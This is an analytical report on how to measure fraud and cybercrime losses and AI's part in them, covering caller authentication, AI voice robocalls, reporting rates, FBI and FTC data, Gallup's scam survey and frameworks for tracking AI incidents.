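2. The company gives the call a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and knows the customer may use that number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means only that it knows where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.
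3. The company creates a short digital record containing both phone numbers, the time and the grade. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it along with the call.
4. Each company on the route passes the record on.
5. The recipient's phone company uses a public certificate to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the details. It can then show the recipient a "verified" mark, or feed the result into the software that labels and blocks calls.

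The signature is lost if the call crosses an older, non-internet part of the network, which has been the main practical weakness. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, which summarises data from the call-analytics firm TNS, the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged in 2025, compared with 17.5% for traffic between smaller carriers. An offender who wants to avoid authentication can therefore send calls through smaller carriers.

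A signature also verifies only the number, not what the caller says. An offender who rents numbers in the ordinary way can qualify for an A grade. At the largest carriers, 93% of signed calls had that grade in 2025, so it can't do much to separate honest callers from dishonest ones.

The best evidence that authentication helped is the fall in complaints just after the 2021 deadline. Between the 2021 and 2022 fiscal years, robocall complaints fell 46%, from 3.43 million to 1.84 million, while complaints about live callers, who have less need to spoof numbers at scale, fell only 19%. But the drop may have had other causes. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from the car-warranty campaign, which had caused a huge number of complaints. YouMail's robocall total was almost the same in calendar years 2021 and 2022, and by 2025 robocall complaints were rising again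 with authentication still in place.

Phone-fraud losses have risen every year since the authentication deadline and were 60% higher in 2025 than in 2021. They might have risen faster without authentication, but the number of reported victims has held steady, which does not suggest that fewer people were being defrauded.

Enforcement now concentrates on the companies that carry the calls. In 2025 a task force of 51 attorneys general wrote to 37 phone companies that it said had broken the FCC's robocall rules or failed to respond properly to tracing requests. It sent copies to 99 other companies that accepted their traffic, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). Like the British approach of making the receiving bank share the cost of refunds, this puts pressure on legitimate businesses that offenders need.

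### AI voices

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had given them an A, the highest caller-authentication grade, although Kramer had spoofed the number. It paid $1 million to settle the case. No money was stolen, but the case showed that calls using a cloned voice could pass caller authentication.

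On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already banned most calls to mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient had agreed to them. Companies may still use AI voices to call customers who have consented. The ruling's main effect was to stop callers from arguing that the law didn't cover a voice able to hold a conversation because it isn't a recording. Fraudulent calls were already illegal, so the ruling affects offenders mostly through the phone companies and marketers they rely on. In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the ruling's authority by deciding that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the law.

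Neither of the main public data series counts AI voices. YouMail sorts calls by purpose, and the FTC sorts complaints by whether the caller was live or a robocall. Someone who has had a fluent conversation with an AI may well report a live caller, so a rise in AI calling could appear in the statistics as a fall in robocalls.

Phone-fraud losses show no clear effect from AI voices so far. They grew 6.5% in 2023, 11.5% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, as one would expect if AI voices were spreading. However, losses across all the contact methods the FTC records, including those that involve no voice, also grew 16% in 2025. The phone's share of losses stayed at about 15%, when it should have risen if AI voices were adding much to fraud.

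## How far reported losses can be trusted

Figures on the growth of fraud mostly cover reported cases, and most victims don't report. Nobody knows how much money the unreported cases involve, or whether their share is growing. Some forecasters argue that the data cannot support a forecast because this uncertainty is larger than any effect AI is likely to have had so far. If they are right, no method could detect AI's effect from the reported totals.

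GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, makes the most detailed case for this view. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates of the global cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate, which covers hacking as well as fraud, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the data are "too incomplete and ambiguous for incremental AI-driven increases to be directly detectable".

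A baseline is useful because some AI companies have treated roughly $100 billion of extra damage as a threshold for catastrophic harm. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, AI would reach that threshold by raising costs 20%. The new total of $600 billion would still be well within the uncertainty interval of the original estimate, so AI could do $100 billion of damage a year without anyone being able to detect it in the totals.

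### How GovAI reached $500 billion

The estimate consists of about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, $200 billion in losses for individuals, and $100 billion of spending on security.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, 16% of those reported some harm such as stolen money, and each harmed firm's worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $730 per firm across all British firms. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to scale Britain up to the world. The result is about $180 billion, which they rounded up.

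The multiplier of 3 is a judgement, and the estimated total depends heavily on it. Firms that suffered attacks reported about 20 each a year. If only the worst one cost anything, the world total would be about $60 billion. If all 20 cost as much as the worst, it would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers thought the true figure was nearer the low end.

For individuals, they used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, who had lost an average of $49 each to six types of cybercrime. They multiplied this by 1.25 for inflation, by 267 million adults, and by 3.8 for the size of the world economy relative to the American one, then divided by the six types' share of all cybercrime against individuals. Their table of inputs gives this share as 14%, but their formula uses 30%, the figure for 2019. The result is $207 billion with 30% and $444 billion with 14%. Using 14% would raise the overall total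 from $500 billion to about $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

The security figure is half of what firms spend on cybersecurity worldwide, because nobody knows how the spending divides between prevention and repair.

Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated global losses from the $16.6 billion recorded by the FBI's IC3 in 2024. They multiplied by 3.8 to include the rest of the world, assuming it loses money in proportion to its economy. If victims report 10% of losses, the global total is $631 billion (16.6 × 10 × 3.8). If they report 90%, it is $70 billion (16.6 ÷ 0.9 × 3.8). The 10% comes from a remark by the head of IC3 that complaints represented 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. The basis for that remark is unclear, and 90% is a deliberately extreme assumption, but the FBI data alone can't rule out anything in between.

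### What the reporting rate does to growth

An unknown reporting rate does much more harm to an estimate of the level of fraud than to an estimate of its growth. Reported losses in a year are

R = r × V × A

where r is the reporting rate (here the share of lost money that victims report), V is the number of victims and A is their average loss. Between two years, growth is

R₂ ÷ R₁ = (r₂ ÷ r₁) × (V₂ ÷ V₁) × (A₂ ÷ A₁)

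If the reporting rate r is the same in both years, it cancels, so reported losses grow exactly as fast as actual losses, whether victims report 5% of their losses or 50%.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion. The group assumed that victims report about 14% of scams, according to Newser's *Americans May Be Losing $119B a Year to Scams*, and dividing the FBI's IC3 total of $16.6 billion by 0.14 gives about $119 billion. The group's update for 2025 is $148.2 billion, up 25.8%, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate is seven times the FBI's figure, but it adds no information about growth because the IC3 total also rose 25.8%, from $16.6 billion to $20.877 billion.

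A changing reporting rate is a different matter. Suppose actual losses stay flat while victims become slightly more willing to report.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0% |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 12% | |
| Reported losses | $10 billion | $12 billion | 20% |

A forecaster who saw only the last row would infer substantial growth in a fraud that wasn't growing. Much smaller changes in the reporting rate, too small for anyone to measure, could hide or imitate an effect of AI. If losses were growing 21% a year, a rise in the reporting rate from 10% to 10.4% over a year would make reported losses grow about 26% (1.21 × 1.04 ≈ 1.26), just as they would if AI had raised the growth of losses to 26%.

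The argument is weaker over longer periods. IC3 losses rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Reporting alone could explain that only if the reporting rate had risen from, say, 10% to about 50%, or from 5% to 25%. Nothing suggests a change that large, so most of the rise in reported losses must be real, even though the rise in any single year could partly reflect a change in reporting. The case against forecasting the uplift from AI is therefore much stronger than the case against forecasting the reported total.

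### Whether victims report more than they used to

The best evidence that victims report fraud at a stable rate comes from surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and that complaint rates hardly varied between the three surveys. But the surveys end in 2017, before most of the growth in reported losses.

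Anderson also found that about 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to one of these bodies, compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. The overall reporting rate can therefore change with the mix of frauds, even if victims of each fraud are as likely to complain as before. Suppose victims report 20% of debt-relief losses and 1% of weight-loss losses, and total losses from the two frauds stay at $1 billion. If debt relief grows from a tenth of the total to a fifth, reported losses rise 66%, from $29 million to $48 million.

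Reported losses also depend on how agencies collect reports. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) cites a study by two economists, which found that reports rose substantially after a redesign made the agency's reporting website easier to use, and that the share filed by older adults rose most. The FTC also added 70 data sources to its Consumer Sentinel database in 2025, bringing the total to nearly 180 by March 2026. Reported fraud losses in Sentinel rose 27% in 2025, from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion, but the FTC doesn't say how much of the rise came through the new sources. It later put the 2024 total at $12.8 billion, which lowers the growth to 24%.

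Losses reported to Sentinel have grown about as steadily as those reported to IC3. They were more than $6 billion in 2021, nearly $9 billion in 2022 and over $10 billion in 2023, according to the FTC. IC3 supplies some of Sentinel's data, so Sentinel is not a fully independent check on IC3's figures.

The FTC's figures for people aged 60 and over offer a better test, since they leave out the IC3 reports.

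| Loss reported | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | +39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | +183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | +351% |

If older people had become more willing to report, or found it easier, reports of small losses should have risen about as much as reports of large ones. Reports of small losses rose by 39%, while this group's total reported losses quadrupled, from about $600 million to $2.4 billion. A general rise in reporting could explain a 39% increase in losses but not the rest. It is possible that people who lost large sums became much more willing to report and others didn't, but there is no obvious reason for that.

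### The FTC's adjustment for unreported losses

The FTC has made two estimates of total fraud losses in 2024, including those not reported to Sentinel: $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. Both use a study of nine FTC cases that compared the customers in each company's records with the people who had complained about it. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. The FTC divided the reported losses in each size band by an assumed reporting rate.

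| Size of loss | Reported | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0%) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (100%) |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two estimates differ only in the reporting rate they assume for losses of $10,000 or more. These losses made up 13% of the reports with a loss and 93% of the money. None of the study's nine cases had an average loss that high, so it gives no reporting rate for losses of that size. The FTC calls the lower estimate very conservative because it assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. In 2026 the agency gave Congress only the higher estimate, that fraud could have cost consumers as much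 as $195.9 billion in 2024.

### Gallup's survey

A victimisation survey avoids the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people whether they were defrauded. The polling company Gallup ran one for the Stop Scams Alliance in January and February 2026, published as *United States of Scams* (2026). It sampled 5,173 American adults from a panel that Gallup recruits mostly by dialling random phone numbers, and the margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 percentage points. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, so the survey left out most card fraud and identity theft.

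About 6% of adults, or an estimated 15.1 million people, had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup calculated total losses as

5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 average loss = $68 billion

Respondents described only the most costly scam in their household, so counting repeat victims' other losses would raise the total. They reported the amount originally lost, including any money later recovered, but in 66% of cases the victim recovered nothing.

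Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. That figure comes from 472 people with a scam victim in the household, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect.

Gallup's $68 billion in losses is 4.3 times Sentinel's $15.9 billion for 2025 and 3.3 times IC3's $20.9 billion, though IC3 also counts losses by businesses. Sentinel's 2025 losses equal 23% of Gallup's total, but the 988,000 or so reports with a loss that it received in 2024 equal only 6.5% of Gallup's 15.1 million victims. People who lose more are therefore evidently more likely to report.

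Gallup's respondents described the same pattern, with victims reporting 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. If the FTC had assumed a 20% reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more, its estimate for 2024 would have been about $79 billion (7.7 + 11.8 + 59). That is close to Gallup's figure for the following year, though some of the agreement may be luck, because only 59 respondents described a scam that was reported to federal agencies.

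Victims are more likely to report larger losses, so reported fraud could grow faster than actual fraud as losses increase. On Gallup's figures, 11% of victims who lose $1,500 report it, which makes the average reported loss $165 per victim, counting those who don't report. If they each lost $3,000, 20% would report it and the average would be $600. Actual losses would double while reported losses rose 3.6-fold. The average loss per IC3 complaint roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, so this effect may explain some of the growth in the FBI's total.

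Overall, Gallup's respondents said that 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 4.8% in Anderson's study. The difference may not reflect a large rise in reporting, because the surveys covered different frauds. The median loss was $100 in the FTC's 2017 survey and $500 in Gallup's. Some people may also remember making a report that they never filed. If 10% of Gallup's victims had reported to the FTC, as respondents said, the agency should have received about 1.5 million reports with a loss, about 50% more than Sentinel recorded from all its sources in 2024.

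### How a few answers can decide a survey

Surveys have their own weakness, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley described in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Fraud losses are concentrated among so few people that a representative sample of the population doesn't give a representative sample of losses. In most of the surveys Florêncio and Herley examined, a few very large, unverified answers made up most of the estimate, and in some surveys only one or two did.

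Errors in the answers don't cancel out either. Someone who lost nothing can claim to have lost $50,000, but nobody can claim a loss of minus $50,000 to balance it. The errors are therefore almost always upward, as the essay reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* explains.

SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes an example in which a survey of 5,000 people represents a population of 200 million, so researchers multiply every dollar claimed by 40,000. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 are victims. In one year, 99 of them lost $500 each and one says he lost $250,000. The next year, all 100 lost $500 each.

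| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary victims | 99 × $500 × 40,000 = $1.98 billion | 100 × $500 × 40,000 = $2.0 billion |
| One large answer | $250,000 × 40,000 = $10 billion | none |
| Estimated national losses | $11.98 billion | $2.0 billion |

The estimate falls by 83%, although 99 of the 100 victims had the same experience. The large answer may be true. If one person in 5,000 really lost that much, the first year's estimate is reasonable, but whether the next sample includes such a person is mostly chance.

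Survey estimates of fraud losses have varied widely. According to Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims*, the FTC's estimate of what identity theft cost fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion two years later, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. GovAI's estimate of individual losses also rests on few people. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 average loss, and only 1.1% of respondents, or about 108 people, had lost money to it.

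Gallup's survey has the same problem, but Gallup reports it openly. About 300 respondents were victims themselves (5.8% of 5,173), and each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $100,000 adds $5.2 billion to the total. Gallup put the 95% confidence interval for the average loss at $2,055 to $7,725, which makes the interval for total losses $33 billion to $114 billion.

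With errors this large, a repeat of the survey could hardly measure growth in losses. If its interval had the same relative width, Gallup would need to find losses about 2.4 times as high (e raised to √2 × ½ × ln(114 ÷ 33)) before the increase was clearly more than sampling error. At 26% a year, losses would take nearly four years to grow that much.

The share of adults who were victims is much easier to measure, because a person who lost $100,000 counts the same as one who lost $100. The margin of error on Gallup's 5.8% is about 0.75 points, so a repeat survey could detect a change of roughly a fifth in the number of victims. That would be a useful test of whether AI lets offenders reach people they used to ignore, but not of whether it makes each theft larger.

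### Changing definitions, recovered money and inflation

Even good surveys can measure growth in fraud only if they ask the same questions each time. Anderson estimated that 10.8% of adults, or 25.6 million people, were victims of fraud in 2011, and the FTC put the 2017 figure at 15.9%, or about 40 million. Combined with Gallup's estimate of 15.1 million for 2025, these figures would mean that the number of victims rose by more than half and then fell by more than 60%, while reported losses multiplied. The fall is probably due to the FTC's broader definition of fraud, which included things such as weight-loss products that didn't work and unauthorised club memberships.

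A survey that keeps its questions fixed misses the frauds that offenders invent later. The six crimes covered by the 2020 survey that GovAI used made up 30% of individuals' complaints to IC3 in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. A survey that repeated those questions today would miss most of the investment fraud behind the recent growth.

Changes in how the FBI sorts complaints may have moved some losses into business email compromise in 2023. The FBI's "exposed" losses for that crime also include attempted thefts. It is also unclear what counts as a loss. IC3 recorded $364 million of losses from business data breaches in 2024, although a breach involves no obvious transfer of money to a criminal.

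IC3 asks people who file complaints for details of the transactions, which should discourage invented losses, but neither IC3 nor the FTC can check every claim. Exaggeration wouldn't affect growth rates if it inflated reported losses by the same proportion every year.

Subtracting recovered money barely changes the growth in reported losses. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team and the banks froze $469 million in 2024 and $679 million in 2025. If IC3's totals include all of this money, subtracting it lowers 2025 growth from 25.8% to 25.2%.

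Inflation has a larger effect. IC3's total doubled between 2022 and 2025 while consumer prices rose about 10%, so reported losses grew about 84% in real terms (2.03 ÷ 1.10). Annual growth over the three years was 27% in current dollars and 23% after inflation. Inflation will also account for much of the money in forecasts for 2030 and beyond, and forecasters rarely say whether they have adjusted for it.

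### Who publishes the estimates

Many of the largest figures come from companies that sell fraud protection. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors may inflate their estimates because large numbers attract publicity, and some of the vendor figures they reviewed had no published method.

F-Secure, which sells security software to consumers, surveyed 10,000 people and put the number of American scam victims at 40 million, more than two and a half times Gallup's estimate. According to *AI-powered scams drove surge in fraud attempts during 2025* (Çelebi, 2026), F-Secure also said that the number of people losing money had more than doubled in a year, but neither IC3 nor Sentinel recorded anything like a doubling. The headline of TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient* said that fraud had "hit" over half of Americans in 2025, but the article's 56% figure was for consumers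 who encountered scam attempts at least once a month.

Gallup's survey also had funders with an interest in the results, including JPMorganChase, Meta, AT&T and the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Feedzai (2026) used the findings to market its software, and quoted an average loss of $5,578 beside the totals of 15.1 million victims and $68 billion. At that average, 15.1 million victims would lose $84 billion, not $68 billion. The $5,578 includes scams against other members of the household, and Gallup used $4,371 to calculate its total. Still, Gallup published its questions, calculation and confidence interval, so outsiders can check for bias, which they can't do with most vendors' figures.

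As with reporting rates, exaggerating losses by the same proportion every year inflates the level but doesn't affect the growth rate. Vendors' figures mislead forecasters more when a vendor changes its method or its definition of a victim from year to year, or when someone combines estimates from different companies and treats the difference between them as growth.

### Looking for AI outside the totals

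Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that researchers look for AI's effect in signs such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people scam operations employ, rather than in total losses. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would weigh the evidence for each type of crime and judge whether AI had raised its damage by, say, 20%.

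The employment figures look the most promising for fraud, because the case for fast growth depends on software replacing the people who talk to victims. But scam compounds don't publish staff numbers, and their workforce could also shrink because of police raids. The panel would still have to estimate the uplift, because forum posts and code samples show how widely offenders have adopted AI, not how much it earns them.

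## How much fraud already involves AI

The first official count of AI in reported fraud, published in April 2026, was small. The FBI tagged 22,364 of the complaints that IC3 received in 2025 as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The tag shows only that a complaint mentions AI, though KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) presents the $893 million as the amount people lost to AI-related scams.

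### Which complaints carry the tag

Investment scams account for 71% of the tagged losses but only 19% of the tagged complaints. The table shows the largest types of crime and two smaller ones.

| Type of crime | Tagged complaints | Tagged losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
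| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All tagged complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The 135 business email compromise (BEC) complaints tagged as involving AI had an average loss of $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. The 2024 theft of roughly $25 million from Arup was nearly as large as all the tagged BEC losses of 2025. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, one of the most publicised uses of voice cloning, brought in just over $5 million.

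Reported losses are a poor measure of the harm from employment fraud. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews and are sometimes detected because their lips don't match the sound. Most seem to want access to the employer's network, so a successful case may leave the employer with little financial loss to report.

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 tagged complaints, with losses of $352 million. They filed 20% of all IC3 complaints but only 14% of the tagged ones. Offenders may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognise it. Their share of losses was similar, at 37% of all IC3 losses and 39% of tagged losses. Children aged 17 or younger filed 355 tagged complaints, with losses of $126,391.

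These breakdowns are approximate. The types of crime in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out 40% of the tagged complaints and 11% of the tagged losses. One table in the report lists 7,623 tagged complaints involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, while another lists 8,712, with losses of $742 million. Even on the lower figure, cryptocurrency was involved in 74% of tagged losses, compared with 54% of all IC3 losses.

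### How a complaint gets the tag

A complaint that has been assigned a crime type can also carry the "AI Related" descriptor, on the sole condition that the reported information refers to artificial intelligence. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, takes this to mean that the person who filed the complaint referred to AI directly. The definition doesn't require anyone to check whether AI produced the emails or recordings involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the $632 million in investment losses "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

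In 2023 and 2024, the FBI did not tag complaints that mentioned AI, so their growth in 2025 is unknown. If 5,000 complaints mentioned AI in 2024, mentions grew 347% in 2025. If 20,000 did, they grew 12%, and if 30,000 did, they fell 25%. The Dallas Morning News (2026) reported that AI-related losses were a small share of the total but rising. They were probably rising, but the FBI's data can't show it. The bureau could search the text of its 2024 complaints for references to AI, much as it made a special count of scams for congressional auditors.

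The tag misses a lot of AI use because victims often can't tell that AI was involved, just as volunteers mistook Gressel and colleagues' AI agent for a human. PPC Land considers an undercount almost certain.

The FBI argues that the investment losses tagged as AI-related are an undercount. It says the gap between them and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

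Better evidence comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues, in which scam-operation insiders described using ChatGPT daily. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI blames it largely on operations of this kind in Southeast Asia. If those insiders are typical, offenders may have used AI for at least one step of the scams behind about a third of the losses reported to IC3 ($7.2 billion of $20.9 billion), eight times the tagged share.

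The tag also includes cases it shouldn't. A victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call from a good human mimic. A victim of a fake trading platform that promised "AI-powered" returns would mention AI even if the offender never used it, as might one who asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine. Some tagged complaints aren't about fraud, including 763 about harassment or stalking. Another 63 concern copyright and counterfeiting. They account for 38% of all reported losses to that crime ($10.1 million of $26.7 million), a far higher share than for any other type. Some of these complaints may come from people who accuse an AI company of copying their work.

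Undercounting is probably the larger error, but nobody has measured either one.

### How the tagged total could double by itself

The number of complaints tagged as AI-related depends on how many victims think to mention AI, and publicity can change that quickly. Many people will have learned to suspect AI from the FBI's report and news coverage of it. The example below uses invented rates that roughly reproduce the 2025 count.

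| | 2025 | 2026, more publicity | 2026, more AI that is harder to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Complaints where the offender used AI | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of these that mention AI | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Share of other complaints that mention AI | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Tagged complaints | 22,200 | 44,400 | 20,400 |

With more publicity, the tagged count doubles even though offenders use AI as often as before. In the last column, they use it twice as often, but the count falls by 8%. The count would also double more easily if total complaints grew. If the total rose 17%, as it did in 2025, the share of complaints that mention AI would have to rise only 1.7-fold (2 ÷ 1.17) for the count to double.

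Tagged losses could double even more easily. In 2025, investment fraud victims whose complaints lacked the AI tag lost about $8.0 billion. If one in nine of them had mentioned AI, and their losses were average, the tagged total would have been about $890 million higher. Victims may well mention AI more readily when asked. Gallup's respondents said that AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of scams, over five times IC3's 2.2%, though the two sources cover different crimes.

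### Estimating deepfake investment scams

A rising count of AI incidents can mean that AI is doing more harm each time offenders use it, that they are using it more, or that people are reporting it more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, propose a way to separate these, borrowing from how epidemiologists track diseases. (Another version of the paper has the title *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.)

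An analyst starts with a monitoring question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, what harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm (H) and exposure (E) separately. Confidence is high if an authoritative source gives the number directly, medium if the analyst derives it from related data, and low if it rests on expert opinion. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

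The last step is to compare the change in exposure (E) with the change in harm per exposure (H ÷ E). If both rise, the problem is "escalating". If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing. If exposure falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when harm per exposure also falls.

For fraud, they asked how many US residents exposed to online investment scams involving deepfakes lose money each year, and compared 2024 with 2025. They first searched a public database of AI incidents, drawn mostly from news reports, and found 13 matching incidents for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The number of people harmed in the 2025 incidents could have been anywhere from 23 to 970,166, a range too wide to use alone.

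They therefore turned to IC3, in three steps.

1. IC3 received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, but only about 4,400 mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues thought the real share was probably higher.
2. They took the roughly 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams instead, because the FBI associates these scams with AI-generated media.
3. They multiplied by about 20, on the basis of the 4.8% complaint rate from the FTC-sponsored surveys. This gives 1.24 million victims (62,000 × 20). The same calculation for 2024 gives about 850,000.

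Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the 62,000 complaints involved a deepfake, and they give the harm estimate low confidence. The 1.24 million figure counts all of them as deepfake cases, so it is an upper estimate at best. The multiplier is also doubtful, because the typical loss in those surveys was small, while these victims lost about $117,000 on average. Gallup's 20% reporting rate for losses of $2,000 or more would make the multiplier 5.

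| Complaints used | Multiplier | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrency investment scams (62,000) | 20 | 1,240,000 |
| All cryptocurrency investment scams (62,000) | 5 | 310,000 |
| AI-tagged investment scams (4,356) | 20 | 87,000 |
| AI-tagged investment scams (4,356) | 5 | 22,000 |

The highest estimate is 57 times the lowest, and it fits poorly with Gallup's estimate that American adults lost $68 billion to all scams. If 1.24 million people each lost $117,000, they lost $145 billion, more than twice Gallup's total. Unreported losses are usually smaller than reported ones, which would narrow the gap, but probably not by enough for both the count and the assumption that every case involved a deepfake to be correct.

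The method uses the same multiplier in both years, so the choice of multiplier doesn't affect growth. Estimated harm grew by a factor of about 1.5, which is the growth in complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams. The method can't detect any change in the share involving deepfakes.

Exposure, the number of deepfake investment scams that people encountered, is harder to estimate because it includes scams they ignored. About 249 million American adults use the internet, but that number has been stable since 2023, so it can't explain any growth in exposure. Mengesha and colleagues relied on security companies' percentages for deepfake attacks in general and concluded with low confidence that exposure was rising.

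Their verdict was "unclassifiable" because harm and exposure were probably both rising, but they couldn't tell from the data which was rising faster. They leaned towards "mitigating", which would mean that people are getting better at avoiding these scams.

In the paper's probabilistic version of the method, even a little uncertainty can prevent a classification. Each estimate gets an uncertainty factor u, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Suppose estimated harm grew 1.5-fold, estimated exposure doubled, and u is 2 for all four estimates. The probability that exposure rose is then 92%, and the probability that harm per exposure fell is 66%. For each trend, the method subtracts the probability of the less likely direction from that of the more likely one, giving 0.83 and 0.32. It multiplies the two and treats the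 result, 0.26, as the chance that the data support any classification. The method would therefore assign a 74% probability to "unclassifiable", although estimated exposure doubled.

The same method gives firmer answers when records are better. American companies must report crashes involving self-driving cars, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. For these crashes, the method gives a 91% probability of "mitigating".

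Mengesha and colleagues also declined to classify the trend in harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records didn't give the firm's size, so the fall may be noise. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, they used an older pair of Verizon reports and judged with medium confidence that the harm was increasing.

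### Other ways of counting AI

Other organisations count AI-enabled fraud in different places, and each count can rise for reasons unrelated to fraud.

| Source | What it counts | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| IC3's tag | Complaints that mention AI | Publicity about AI scams |
| Victimisation surveys | Victims who believe AI played a part | Publicity, or a change in the question |
| AI developers | Accounts they caught misusing their models | Better detection, or more customers |
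| Blockchain analysts | Payments to cryptocurrency addresses they link to scams | Newly identified addresses, or a higher cryptocurrency price |
| Identity-check vendors | Deepfakes that their software flagged | New clients, or more sensitive software |

AI developers, unlike victims, can see what offenders ask a model to do. Verizon analysed 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The median user sought help with about 15 different hacking techniques, and a few sought help with 40 to 50. Most of these users were hackers, so the figures are of little use for estimating fraud, and they don't measure the money stolen.

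Blockchain analysts follow payments on public ledgers, so they can estimate what scammers received without waiting for victims to complain. That would help in measuring AI-enabled fraud, since most tagged losses involve cryptocurrency. But a ledger doesn't record how the offender persuaded the victim. Analysts can look for payments from a scammer's address to a seller of AI tools, but they will miss anyone who uses a free chatbot or pays by card.

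Identity-check vendors and other security companies publish the highest growth rates. The figures that Mengesha and colleagues used, from a compilation by the security company StingrAI, include a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024, a fourfold (300%) rise in face-swap attacks from 2023 to 2025, and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres from 2024 to 2025. All three figures count detections or attempts, and an attempt that software flags may cause no financial loss.

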